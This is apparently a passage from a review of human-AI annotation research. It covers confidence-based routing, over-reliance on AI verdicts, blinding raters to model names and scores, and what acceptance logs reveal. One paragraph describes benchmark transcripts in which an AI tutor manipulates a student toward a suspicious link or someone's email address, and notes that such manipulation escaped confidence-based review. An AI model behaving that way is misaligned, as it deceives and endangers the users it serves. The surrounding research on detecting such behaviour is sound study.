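| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86%, better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84%, better | Worse |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Selected evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy over all 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It consisted of quotations from web pages, with links to the sources, and left out the AI's conclusions. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been sound and useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

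The display with evidence, reasoning and a verdict helped raters more than evidence alone where the AI was right, but it made them less accurate where the AI was wrong. Raters who saw it were right on 69.8% of all sentences and 86% of those the AI got right. These figures imply that they were right on only about 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.5% for unassisted raters. Over the 280 sentences, this display would add about 25 correct judgments where the AI was right and lose about 18 where it was wrong. Evidence alone would add about 14 where the AI was right and 3 where it was wrong.

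If the same rates held for a more accurate model, the display with the verdict would overtake evidence alone in overall accuracy once the model was right on more than about 74% of the items. This estimate is rough because people make fewer mistakes on easy items and so have less to gain. But Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. A team that tests displays on all its data could therefore choose the wrong one for the items people will see.

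Raters still did worse than unassisted raters when they saw a wrong verdict along with the AI's confidence in it. Some displays gave that confidence as a percentage with a word such as "low", and the true figure for these sentences was never above 62%. The raters had also read several warnings that the AI could be wrong.

The results don't show that a verdict on its own is safe. Among the displays with no significant harm, the largest drop was nearly as big as the drop for a verdict with confidence (0.343 against 0.356 on the regression's scale). The overall advantage of evidence is also less certain than its p-value of 0.023 suggests, because Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the same unassisted group. If none of the displays had an effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one p-value that low would still turn up nearly one time in five.

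Showing the two opposing outputs did no clear harm, but it didn't help either. Raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest display, and the team had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, so a better version might help.

All nine kinds of help made raters slower, so the saving in labour came entirely from routing. Raters took longest when shown only search results, perhaps because they had nothing else to go on and read them carefully.

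A bonus for accuracy made little difference in a separate test, where raters who got at least 80% of their answers right earned an extra payment equal to their hourly pay. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, which was not significant, and people who saw the verdict with evidence and reasoning still over-relied on it. The bonus in the greenhouse-gas experiment, which was much smaller and harder to earn, also had no effect.

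### Other tests of what to show

According to *ACT as Human* (2025), in most routing systems for language-model labels, a model labels the items, a verifier scores the labels, and people redo the ones that look doubtful. The systems differ mainly in the verifier, which may be a second language model or a smaller classifier trained on human labels.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, trained a verifier on 150 features drawn from the text, the model's label and the model's written explanation. Megagon Labs, which has built an annotation tool around this approach, reports in a summary of the work that the verifier found wrong labels better than a common measure based on the model's own probabilities.

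Wang and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to relabel items with no help, with the model's label, or with its label and explanation. More help made workers more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and adding the explanation made no difference. Across all items, workers did best with both the label and the explanation on a task about how two sentences relate. On a second task, judging the stance of a text, results did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

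This matches what Jain and colleagues found for verdicts, but Wang's experiment had no screen that showed sources without a label. Two other studies are relevant to that option. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues) compared language models with search engines as aids for 80 crowdworkers checking claims. People who read the model's explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they over-relied on wrong explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or inconsistent explanations.

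A project can also tell people that the model passed an item on to them without revealing what it predicted. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 80 wildlife photos on which the AI had deferred. Each participant saw 20 photos with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. Participants were significantly more accurate when told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that how people understand a task affects how much attention they give it, so the note may have led participants to look harder.

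The design made the predictions look particularly bad. The team chose the photos so that the AI was right on about half of those with animals and half of those without, which meant its predictions contained no information. Yet it had been right on nine of the ten practice examples, which gave people reason to trust it. Anyone who could do better than chance would do worse by following it. In the fact-checking study, the AI's verdict was right on 60.5% of the routed sentences, so it still contained some information. Teams should check the model's accuracy on the routed items before deciding whether to show its label, and they shouldn't train people on examples where the model does much better.

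### Raters with more practice

Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence to test majority votes with evidence, so they ran that display again with 264 people. Majorities were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining their labels with the AI's confident labels gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unassisted majorities were used earlier. At the recorded pace of about 15 ratings per hour, collecting 5.5 ratings on each routed sentence would take 104 hours instead of 61.

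However, the unassisted ratings came from the first wave of the study, and the new test was open to everyone who had taken part since. Practice may therefore explain some of the two-point improvement. In a later wave, individual raters working without help were right on 74.1% of the routed sentences, up from 67.3% in the experiment with ten displays and close to the 75.1% that individuals achieved with evidence in the repeat test.

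The later wave offers a fairer comparison, because the team ran all four conditions at the same time with raters from the same pool.

| What practised raters saw | Overall accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Routing was still more accurate than the AI alone (87.7%), but showing evidence no longer gave a significant benefit. The fullest display lowered individual accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Raters who had learned to check facts themselves benefited less from the AI's searches but could still be misled by its wrong verdicts. A display that helps new annotators may therefore become harmful over a months-long project. Keeping a small unassisted group throughout the project would show when that happens.

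### Harder and more varied questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a wider range of questions. Its 1,886 items came from nine sources, including long stories with comprehension questions, expert-level science questions, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. More than 400 crowdworkers answered the same questions.

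The team left out one source on which the AI was right 98% of the time. They used 40% of the remaining items to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds, and tested the result on the other 952. Using separate items for the two steps avoids the main weakness in how Jain and colleagues set their threshold. On the test items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, the crowd majority 49.9% and the best routing method 69.3%.

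That gain of 0.4 points is about four questions. Three came from a set that requires web searches, where accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%. This set is the closest to the task in the earlier fact-checking study. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could be zero or somewhat larger than 0.4 points.

The gain was small partly because the crowd was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items. Even perfect routing would therefore have added at most 8.9 points. But the actual methods achieved less than a twentieth of that, because confidence did not identify those items.

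Good calibration doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose a model is right on 77% of items and reports 77% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue about which answers are wrong. Researchers measure this second ability, called discrimination, with a score known as AUROC:

AUROC = P(a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one)

Ties count as half. A score of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. On a set of 191 questions from eight sources, the best method scored 0.81. On 306 transcripts from the three deception sources, all the methods scored about 0.5, so confidence gave little or no information about which answers were right, and recalibration can't add that information.

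People might also have added the most on those transcripts. In one source, an AI tutor sometimes tries to make a student click a suspicious link or find someone's email address. The crowd was slightly more accurate than the AI (83.3% against 81.7%). People caught manipulation that the AI missed, such as steering a conversation toward a researcher's address, while the AI caught technical threats that people missed. Sending items to people by type of threat might therefore work better than sending them by confidence, but Xu and colleagues noticed the pattern afterwards and did not test it.

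They did test two kinds of help on items where the AI was least confident. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test items, of which the AI got 46 right, the results for individuals were:

| Share correct | No help | Two AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The improvement was significant only where the AI was right. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, but it isn't by the definition that Jain and colleagues use, because people did no worse with wrong suggestions than without them. Unassisted people got four in five of the items that the AI got wrong wrong too. Participants adopted a suggestion on 61% of these items. That figure overstates how often they accepted wrong answers, since they were right in 22% of those cases, presumably because the second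 suggested answer was sometimes correct.

Majority voting removed most of the benefit, probably because people who saw the same suggestions made the same mistakes. The majority answer was right on 43 of the 122 items without help and on 47 when people saw the two suggested answers.

For the other kind of help, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and sent people only those on which its confidence was below 0.8. This raised majority accuracy on web-search questions from 45% to 55%, since people could look up each missing fact separately. But on the 17 deception transcripts, the method produced no correct answers. The AI split one conversation with a manipulative tutor into ten questions about gardening, the supposed topic of the lesson. Because it measured confidence on these smaller questions, people were never asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

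### Errors above the threshold

Routing can't correct the model's confident mistakes. In the fact-checking study, 125 of the AI's 236 errors were above the confidence threshold, so more than half would have gone unreviewed. Even if people had labelled all 280 routed sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. Projects that drop translation segments because GPT-4 marked them as error-free have the same problem.

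Raising the threshold would not have helped, because the crowd was less accurate than the AI on the confident sentences. If the crowd had relabelled all 1,638, it would have replaced the AI's 125 errors with about 290 of its own. A verifier like the one Wang and colleagues trained could catch some confident errors, since it uses more than the model's own confidence, but it will also miss some kinds of error.

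A team can estimate how many errors remain by drawing a random sample of the labels above the threshold and having people label those items without seeing the model's answers. In the fact-checking study, a sample of 200 would contain about 15 errors. If the audit found 15 (7.5%), the 95% Wilson confidence interval would be 4.6% to 12.0%, or between 75 and 197 errors among the 1,638 sentences.

The auditors have to be more accurate than the crowd. If the crowd's mistakes were independent of the AI's, crowd majorities would disagree with the AI on about 23% of the confident sentences, three times the AI's true error rate. Most of those disagreements would be the crowd's mistakes. The audit needs people like the trained raters who created the reference standard.

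Auditing 200 sentences with three trained raters each takes 600 ratings. At the crowd's unassisted pace, that would take 24 hours, adding about 40% to the 61 hours spent on the routed sentences, and trained raters probably work more slowly and charge more. Auditing 600 sentences would narrow the interval to roughly 6% to 10% but take 72 hours at the same pace, longer than the routed sentences took.

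An audit of 200 sentences would correct only about 15 of the 125 errors directly. It could lead to more corrections if those errors had something in common. If most involved dates, for instance, the team could send every sentence with a date to trained raters, whatever the model's confidence. The team should also repeat the audit whenever the model or the data changes, because a threshold that worked on last year's items may let through many more errors on new ones.

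## Hiding model identity, scores and authorship from preference raters

Planted errors, audits and confidence thresholds require someone to know the right label for at least some items. When a rater chooses the better of two chatbot answers, there may be no right label, only a preference, and preferences aren't very stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their first choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and there is no way to tell which choice was the mistake in the rest.

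Researchers can still detect anchoring by changing what they tell raters about a text while leaving the text alone. The usual method is to give the same text two different source labels:

label effect = P(rater picks the text, labelled "human") − P(rater picks the text, labelled "AI")

The text is the same in both terms, so a difference beyond chance must come from the labels. Raters who see no label provide a baseline.

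### Exchanging the labels

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to compare texts by people with texts by three language models. The texts were encyclopaedia introductions and AI rewrites of them, news summaries, and persuasive paragraphs. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels, with "Human Generated" on the AI text and "AI Generated" on the human one. Three workers judged each comparison, for a total of 16,200 judgments.

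Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used the same three conditions to study judgments of literary style. They took 30 versions from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 ways, and paired each with GPT-4's attempt at the same style. The 556 participants judged which version in a pair matched the style better.

| Share choosing the human text | No labels | Correct labels | Exchanged labels | Label effect |
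|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33 points |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37 points |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32 points |
| Literary style | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 14 points |

Without labels, raters leaned slightly toward the AI text on all four tasks. With correct labels, they clearly favoured the human text on the first three and were about evenly split on the fourth. A team that had collected only correctly labelled ratings would have concluded that people write better summaries than the models do, while a team that hid the source would have concluded the opposite. (Zhu and colleagues describe the effect of correct labels as increases of 26% to 35%, but these are relative changes. In percentage points, the increases are 15 to 16.)

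It is unclear why the effect was so much smaller for literary style. The question was narrower, and matching a given style may leave less room for a general impression than judging which paragraph is more readable. Some of Zhu's workers may also have read very little. The team discarded responses that took less than 20 seconds, but that cutoff was too low, since nobody can read two persuasive texts of about 240 words each in that time. The typical worker took about four minutes, however, so careless reading probably accounts for only part of the difference. The wording of the labels is an unlikely explanation, because the human label for literary style named a famous author, which should have made it more persuasive.

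### Flawed arguments with a human label

When raters compare two texts, a label that raises one text's share of preferences lowers the other's by the same amount. These experiments therefore can't show whether raters favor texts labeled as human-written or penalize those labeled as machine-written. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) can distinguish the two effects because its participants rated texts one at a time.

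In one study, 505 people rated the logic of 32 online news comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw the same source label on every comment, or no label at all. People working with AI assistance had written all the comments, regardless of the label.

| Label on the comments | Average rating of flawed comments |
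|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

The human label raised the rating of flawed comments by almost a full point, while the AI label left it close to the unlabelled level. Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84, so the human label made flawed comments look nearly as good as sound ones. Participants who saw the human label also finished about three minutes sooner, and they seem to have checked less carefully because they trusted the source. But an unlabelled comment may not be a neutral baseline, since readers can make their own guesses about who wrote it.

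This study comes closer than the others to showing that labels cause errors, because other annotators had already marked which comments were fallacious. But even experts disagree substantially about the comments in this collection, and half of the comments in the study were fallacious, which is unrealistically high.

Labels can favour AI as well as people. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which readers penalised AI involvement in news and creative writing, and other research in which people making decisions preferred to rely on an AI, particularly when they thought it more capable. The competence at the task that a label implies may matter more than whether it names a person or a machine.

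Replacing the raters with language models does not reliably avoid the problem. Haverals and Martin gave their task to 13 models and found a label effect of 34 points, more than twice the effect in humans. But labels barely affected the three models that Nahar and colleagues tested.

### A model's reputation

Developers who collect preferences usually compare one model with another, so a model's reputation matters more to them than whether the author was human. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with a model from OpenAI's GPT family or Anthropic's Claude family. A page introduced the model beforehand, but for two-thirds of participants it described a stronger or weaker model than the one they would use.

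Before starting, people whose model was oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people whose model was undersold rated it at 4.79. Writing a message, recreating an image and inventing funny acronyms with the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The remaining gap is more striking than it looks, because two-thirds of the oversold group were using the weakest model in the family and two-thirds of the undersold group the strongest. Meanwhile, the quality of what people produced depended on the real model and not on the description. (GPT-5 scored the quality, and its scores correlated only weakly with human ones, at 0.30, but human raters agreed with each other no better.)

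These participants rated a single model after a whole session, so the effect may differ in size when raters choose quickly between two answers. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity in any evaluation that depends on user judgment, or else measuring what users expected and adjusting for it.

### How public and private projects blind their raters

Arena, formerly called LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, is a public website that ranks models by user votes. A user enters a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The research group LMSYS announced the site in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), and from the start it revealed the names only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* sets out the current rules:

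- Only votes that users cast while the models are anonymous count toward the official ranking.
- The site draws new models after every vote, even if the user stays in the same chat. Otherwise the user would know both names when voting again.
- Users may also choose two named models to compare side by side, but those votes do not affect the public ranking.
- Models that their developers have not yet released appear under codenames.

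Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes for a rating. A score based on votes cast before the model's release remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

Hiding model names takes raters no extra time, but it means Arena has to leave its side-by-side votes, where names are visible, out of its ranking. Arena still collects these votes for research, and comparing them with the blind votes could give a rough estimate of how much names affect preferences. The two sets of votes would also differ for other reasons, since people who pick two particular models probably ask different questions and may already have a favourite.

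Position is another cue unrelated to quality. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in preference between the first and second answers in its data. Raters may have favoured whichever answer they read last, but stronger models may also have written more of the second answers. Random ordering would have separated these explanations. Even if raters still favour one position, random ordering gives each model that advantage equally often.

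A private project can follow much the same procedure with drafts and labels. In the studies of parsing and translation described earlier, reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced each version. The project has to remove names and also smaller clues to authorship. Haverals and Martin deleted introductory phrases such as "Here is the rewritten version:", and Zhu and colleagues told the models to match the length of the human texts, though AI summaries still averaged 44 words and human ones 36.

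### Scores from a reward model

Projects may also have a reward model's score for each answer before raters see it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows such scores to preference raters, so the case for hiding them is inferred from related research. In the fact-checking study in the previous section, an AI's confidence did not keep its wrong verdicts from misleading raters. Research on film and product recommendation systems provides more direct support.

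Recommender systems predict how much a user will like an item, and later learn from the user's rating. *Is seeing believing?* (2003) found that users tended to rate toward the prediction shown on the screen, whether or not it was accurate, although they could detect systems that manipulated the predictions. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues warn in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that the distorted ratings then contaminate the data the system learns from. A reward model would have the same problem if its scores influenced the raters' choices used to train its successor.

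According to Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game*, people anchored more on a specific number than on a graphic, and more still when they gave their own rating on the same scale. A project that has to show scores could therefore show them as graphics and have raters choose between answers instead of scoring them.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment on preference data for training AI. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and then chose the better of two routes, 35 to 50 times each. One group of 39 saw the points that each route earned, another group of 43 saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Although nobody told them to use the numbers, both groups that saw them chose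 the route with the better number significantly more often than the control group did.

The influence was useful in this case, because systems trained on the choices of people who saw the numbers were usually more likely to learn to play the game well than systems trained on the control group's choices. But the numbers came from the game's true rules, which participants already knew. A reward model's score is only an estimate of what people prefer, so asking raters for their preferences is pointless if they repeat it.

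A team could test the effect directly by swapping the two scores on randomly chosen pairs and showing the real scores on the rest. If showing the higher score beside an answer raised its share of the choices from 50% to 60%, the team would need at least 385 judgments in each condition to detect the effect, as in the earlier planted-error example. Zhu's workers typically took three minutes and earned 42 cents on the shortest task. At those rates, 770 judgments would take about 40 hours and cost $323 plus platform fees. The team should then discard the choices made with swapped scores.

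### Swapping a rater's own choice

Raters may not hold their preferences firmly enough to notice when someone reverses them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people to compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers each. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for a written reason. Four of those pages showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

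Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed. 39 of the 50 raters never objected. The raters' written reasons suggest that "unnoticed" covers several kinds of behaviour.

| What the written reason contained | Trials |
|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the chosen answer | 18 |
| Details from the answer the rater had really chosen | 69 |
| Details from the swapped answer | 42 |
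| General praise that would fit either answer | 71 |

In 42 trials (21%), raters clearly defended the answer they had rejected. In 69 others, their reasons still matched their original choice, perhaps because they wrote from memory and barely looked at the page. Some participants also noticed more than they reported. Counting the questionnaire at the end, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps.

The raters had already judged both answers without help before the record of their choice was changed, so the 91% does not measure anchoring on machine suggestions. The page showed only one answer and did not say whether it had been on the left or the right, so raters had to remember the text to catch the swap. Ordinary preference rating often leaves both answers on the screen and asks for no written reason. Wu points out that having to write a reason could make people either more or less likely to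 notice the swap. The raters never voted again, so it is unclear whether the swap changed their preferences. Language models classified the reasons, with some manual checking.

The experiment weakens the case for using written reasons as a quality check, because a rater can write a fluent reason for a choice she never made.

Wu also trained reward models on data with some preferences reversed. With 10% reversed at random, the smaller of two models lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on test pairs, and with 30% reversed it lost 4.5. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did far more damage and nearly erased the difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Close pairs are probably also where a name or score sways raters most. Wu measured accuracy on test pairs without the added reversals, but if raters had seen the same names while labelling both the training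 and the test data, accuracy might not have dropped at all.

### Testing whether raters recognise the source

Hiding a model's name achieves little if raters recognise its writing. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) notes that an answer's wording can reveal which model wrote it, though less reliably when models write alike. On a site like Arena, where users write the questions, they can also ask a model what it is.

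A project can check by asking raters to guess the source. For two possible sources,

blinding index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all guesses

If raters guess the source correctly 62 times out of 100 and wrongly 38 times, the index is 0.24. It would be 0 if they guessed at random and 1 if they were always right. A negative index means they tend to mistake one source for the other. With 100 guesses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.42, so this team would know that the blinding is imperfect but not by how much. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 1,500 guesses.

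When raters choose among *k* sources, chance alone gives a share of 1/*k*, and the index becomes

(share right − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*)

With four models and 40% right guesses, the index is 0.2.

Zhu and colleagues asked their unlabelled group to guess which text was human and concluded that people could not tell human from AI text. The index was 0.00 for the rewritten introductions and the persuasive paragraphs, but 0.14 for the news summaries, where 57% of guesses were right. With 1,800 guesses, that result is unlikely to be due to chance. People may have recognised the AI summaries by their extra length.

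Whether a leak matters depends on how strongly raters react to the source. If they trusted their guesses as much as they trust a label, recognition would change the human text's share by

blinding index × label effect ÷ 2

For the summaries, this is 0.14 × 37 ÷ 2, or 2.6 percentage points. The true figure is probably smaller, because people are usually less sure of a guess than of a label. Still, 2.6 points can matter in a close contest. On the Elo scale used in chess, which resembles Arena's rating system, winning 52.6% of comparisons instead of 50% is worth about 18 points.

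Recognising an answer's source doesn't always lead raters to favour that answer. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), raters compared revised AI answers with real ones from question-and-answer sites. They more often judged the real answers to be human-written, yet preferred the AI answers 67.4% of the time. The study could detect this difference because raters answered separate questions about preference and source.

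Zhu's workers had to guess the source before giving their preference, which may have made them think about authorship even without labels. Asking for the guess after the vote is better, but a rater who has to guess on one pair will probably look for clues on the next, so the question works best at the end of a session or with a separate group. A rater may also call an answer human because she likes it, so a link between guesses and preferences does not prove that the guess influenced the preference.

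If the index is high, the team could have a program rewrite every answer in one style. But tone and formatting are part of what users like or dislike, and raters would then be judging answers that no user will see.

### What raters lose

Blinding should not remove information that raters need to judge an answer, such as the earlier conversation, the user's instructions and the sources an answer cites. Sometimes this information also hints at which model wrote the answer. A model's way of citing web pages may identify it, for example, but raters need to open the links to check the facts. For factual questions, giving raters a small clue to the model's identity is probably better than having them rate how convincing the answer sounds.

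Knowing the source can also help raters judge a text. Nahar and colleagues chose a task where knowing the author doesn't help, because an argument is equally valid whoever makes it. They note that in other settings a source label may be a useful sign of credibility. Someone reviewing a draft medical summary might look harder for invented details if she knew that a model had written it. A blinded project can partly make up for this by telling reviewers to check every draft for invented details, but checking the drafts written by people takes extra time.

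Ratings made without knowing the source may also be the wrong measure for some decisions. In the study of literary style, readers chose the AI version 55% of the time when they didn't know the source and 48% when they did. A publisher that will have to disclose AI authorship needs the 48% figure. A developer deciding which answers to train a model on needs ratings made with the source hidden, because otherwise the model also learns from raters' opinions about AI.

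A project that needs both blind preferences and a measure of how source names affect them can record a blind choice, reveal the sources and let the rater choose again. Only the first choice should go into the training data, and the next pair should come from newly drawn sources, as on Arena. Comparing the two choices shows how much the names alone change raters' minds, although some raters will keep their first answer to stay consistent.

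## What acceptance rates and time logs can reveal

A team has to plan control groups, planted errors and hidden model names before labelling starts. Most labelling tools, however, already record at no extra cost which suggestions an annotator accepted, what she changed, how long each item was open and in what order she worked. A supervisor can search months of these records for signs that annotators accepted suggestions without checking them, but careful work on good suggestions leaves many of the same signs.

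| Record | Rubber-stamping | Careful work with good suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Near 100%, even where the model is weak | High, but lower where the model is weak |
| Time per item | Short, whatever the item's length | Shorter than from scratch, but longer for long or hard items |
| Edits | Almost none, or cosmetic | Few, mostly on the kinds of item the model gets wrong |
| Order | Fast from the start, or faster and faster | Faster with practice, then steady |
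| Runs of identical answers | Very long | Also long |

Long runs of acceptances are especially easy to misread. If a model is right on 95% of items and its errors fall at random, an annotator who judges every suggestion correctly will have runs of acceptances that average 20. Over 1,000 items, she will probably have three or four runs of at least 50, and a rule that treats such runs as carelessness would flag her each time.

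### Two annotators who both accept 90%

Suppose two annotators each review 1,000 suggestions, of which 900 are right.

| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 873 (97%) | 810 (90%) |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 27 (27%) | 90 (90%) |
| All suggestions accepted | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| Correct decisions | 946 | 820 |

Annotators A and B have the same acceptance rate, but A catches most of the errors, while B's decisions are unrelated to whether a suggestion is right. B would have done better to accept every suggestion, which would have given 900 correct decisions.

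Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, has a measure called d′ ("d-prime") that separates the ability to tell right from wrong suggestions from a general readiness to accept:

d′ = z(share of right suggestions accepted) − z(share of wrong suggestions accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For annotator A, d′ is 1.88 − (−0.61), or about 2.5. For B it is 1.28 − 1.28, or 0. An annotator who starts accepting more or fewer suggestions overall, without getting better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones, keeps roughly the same d′.

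A team can't calculate d′ from a log alone, because the log doesn't record which suggestions were right. The team also needs some items with known answers, including some with wrong suggestions.

Without such items, an acceptance rate is informative only when it is higher than the model's accuracy. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed normal rate, and lists this excess as one of several signs of too much reliance. It also sets a minimum on the errors that got through:

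undercorrection ≥ (acceptance rate − model accuracy) ÷ (1 − model accuracy)

If the model is right on 90% of items and an annotator accepts 99% of its suggestions, she must have accepted at least 90% of the wrong ones. At an acceptance rate of 90%, she could have accepted none of the wrong ones, so this check would flag neither A nor B.

### Acceptance rates over time

If annotators come to trust a model, they may check its suggestions less and accept more of them as the job goes on. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) looked for such a rise in acceptance. Experts in medicine and in teaching read students' explanations of a diagnosis and marked the steps in the reasoning, such as proposing a hypothesis or weighing evidence. Three of the five medical experts and two of the four teaching experts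 received suggestions.

| Suggestions accepted | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 58% | 49% | 62% | 54% |
| Teaching | 59% | 55% | 60% | 43% |

The acceptance rates did not rise steadily. In phase 4, the suggestions came from models trained on each expert's earlier labels, so these models had less data to learn from. The experts rejected nearly half of the suggestions, often because the marked passage began or ended in the wrong place. Judging by these figures alone, the experts were checking carefully.

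Even so, the suggestions influenced them in a way the acceptance rates did not show. In every phase with suggestions, the assisted experts agreed with the model more than the unassisted ones did, by 0.07 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before anyone saw suggestions, the gap had been −0.02 in medicine and 0.03 in teaching. In medicine, a gap of 0.07 remained in a later phase without suggestions. Schulz and colleagues consider the bias negligible because assisted and unassisted experts agreed with each other about as well as two unassisted experts did. This is some reassurance about label quality, though each domain had only two unassisted experts.

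A team needs a control group to measure how much suggestions speed up annotation, even when it knows each person's earlier pace. Experts with suggestions worked 35% faster than before in medicine and 20% faster in teaching. Unassisted experts also became faster, by 21% and 11%, so more than half of the apparent gain was probably due to practice. Agreement was also higher with suggestions in teaching (0.75 against 0.69), while in medicine the difference was small except in one phase, when an unassisted expert's labels diverged sharply.

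Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with beginners in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. (The emissions experiment was by a different Beck.) The team randomly assigned 21 social science students to three groups. The students labelled tweets as supporting, opposing or merely mentioning government measures against the pandemic, or as unrelated to them. One group had no suggestions, one had suggestions from a fixed model, and one had suggestions from a model that the team retrained on each student's own labels during the second round.

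| | No suggestions | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, round 1 | – | 73% | 68% |
| Accepted, round 2 | – | 72% | 69% |
| Accuracy on known tweets | 71% | 91% | 83% |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

The stable acceptance rates are evidence that students did not grow more complacent. Beck, Lee and colleagues conclude from them that students remained critical, but the students could also have been equally anchored from start to finish. The evidence on the translators described earlier is ambiguous in the same way, because their mix of edits stayed constant throughout the job.

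The known tweets don't settle the question, because the team had also used them to train the model. Its suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of these 60 tweets for the fixed-model group and 94% for the other, so the first group saw only about two wrong suggestions and the second about four. The test therefore measured whether students accept right suggestions but barely tested whether they catch wrong ones. On tweets held back from training, the model was right 68% of the time. Students who accept about 70% of its suggestions could be judging them well, or could be accepting right and wrong ones at the same rate.

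### Time per item

One student in that study spent less than a second per tweet on average and accepted almost every suggestion, while everyone else took at least seven seconds. The tweets averaged about 185 characters, which take most people several seconds to read, so Beck, Lee and colleagues removed this student's labels.

Extreme cases like this are the best use of time logs. A team can set a reading-time floor below which nobody could have read the item:

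floor in seconds = 60 × words in the item ÷ fastest plausible reading speed in words per minute

At a top reading speed of 500 words per minute, a 150-word text takes at least 18 seconds to read. The minimum time has to scale with the length of the item, or annotators will be flagged for finishing short texts quickly.

Even a lenient minimum time can wrongly flag a rater. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words each and rated them on six qualities. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. To finish a pair in 108 seconds, a rater would have to read 500 words per minute, about twice the usual adult speed, with no time spent on the ratings. The team kept the fastest rater because that person had extensive training in rapid literary reading.

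The team also checked how removing this person's ratings would affect the results. According to a later version of the paper, it moved the overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, while removing some slower raters moved them by up to 4.1. The findings therefore didn't depend on the fast rater, but that rater may still have been careless. If six people preferred one set of stories 60% of the time and a seventh answered at random, dropping the seventh would move the result by 1.4 points. Including a few pairs with a known answer would have been a better test of whether the rater was careful.

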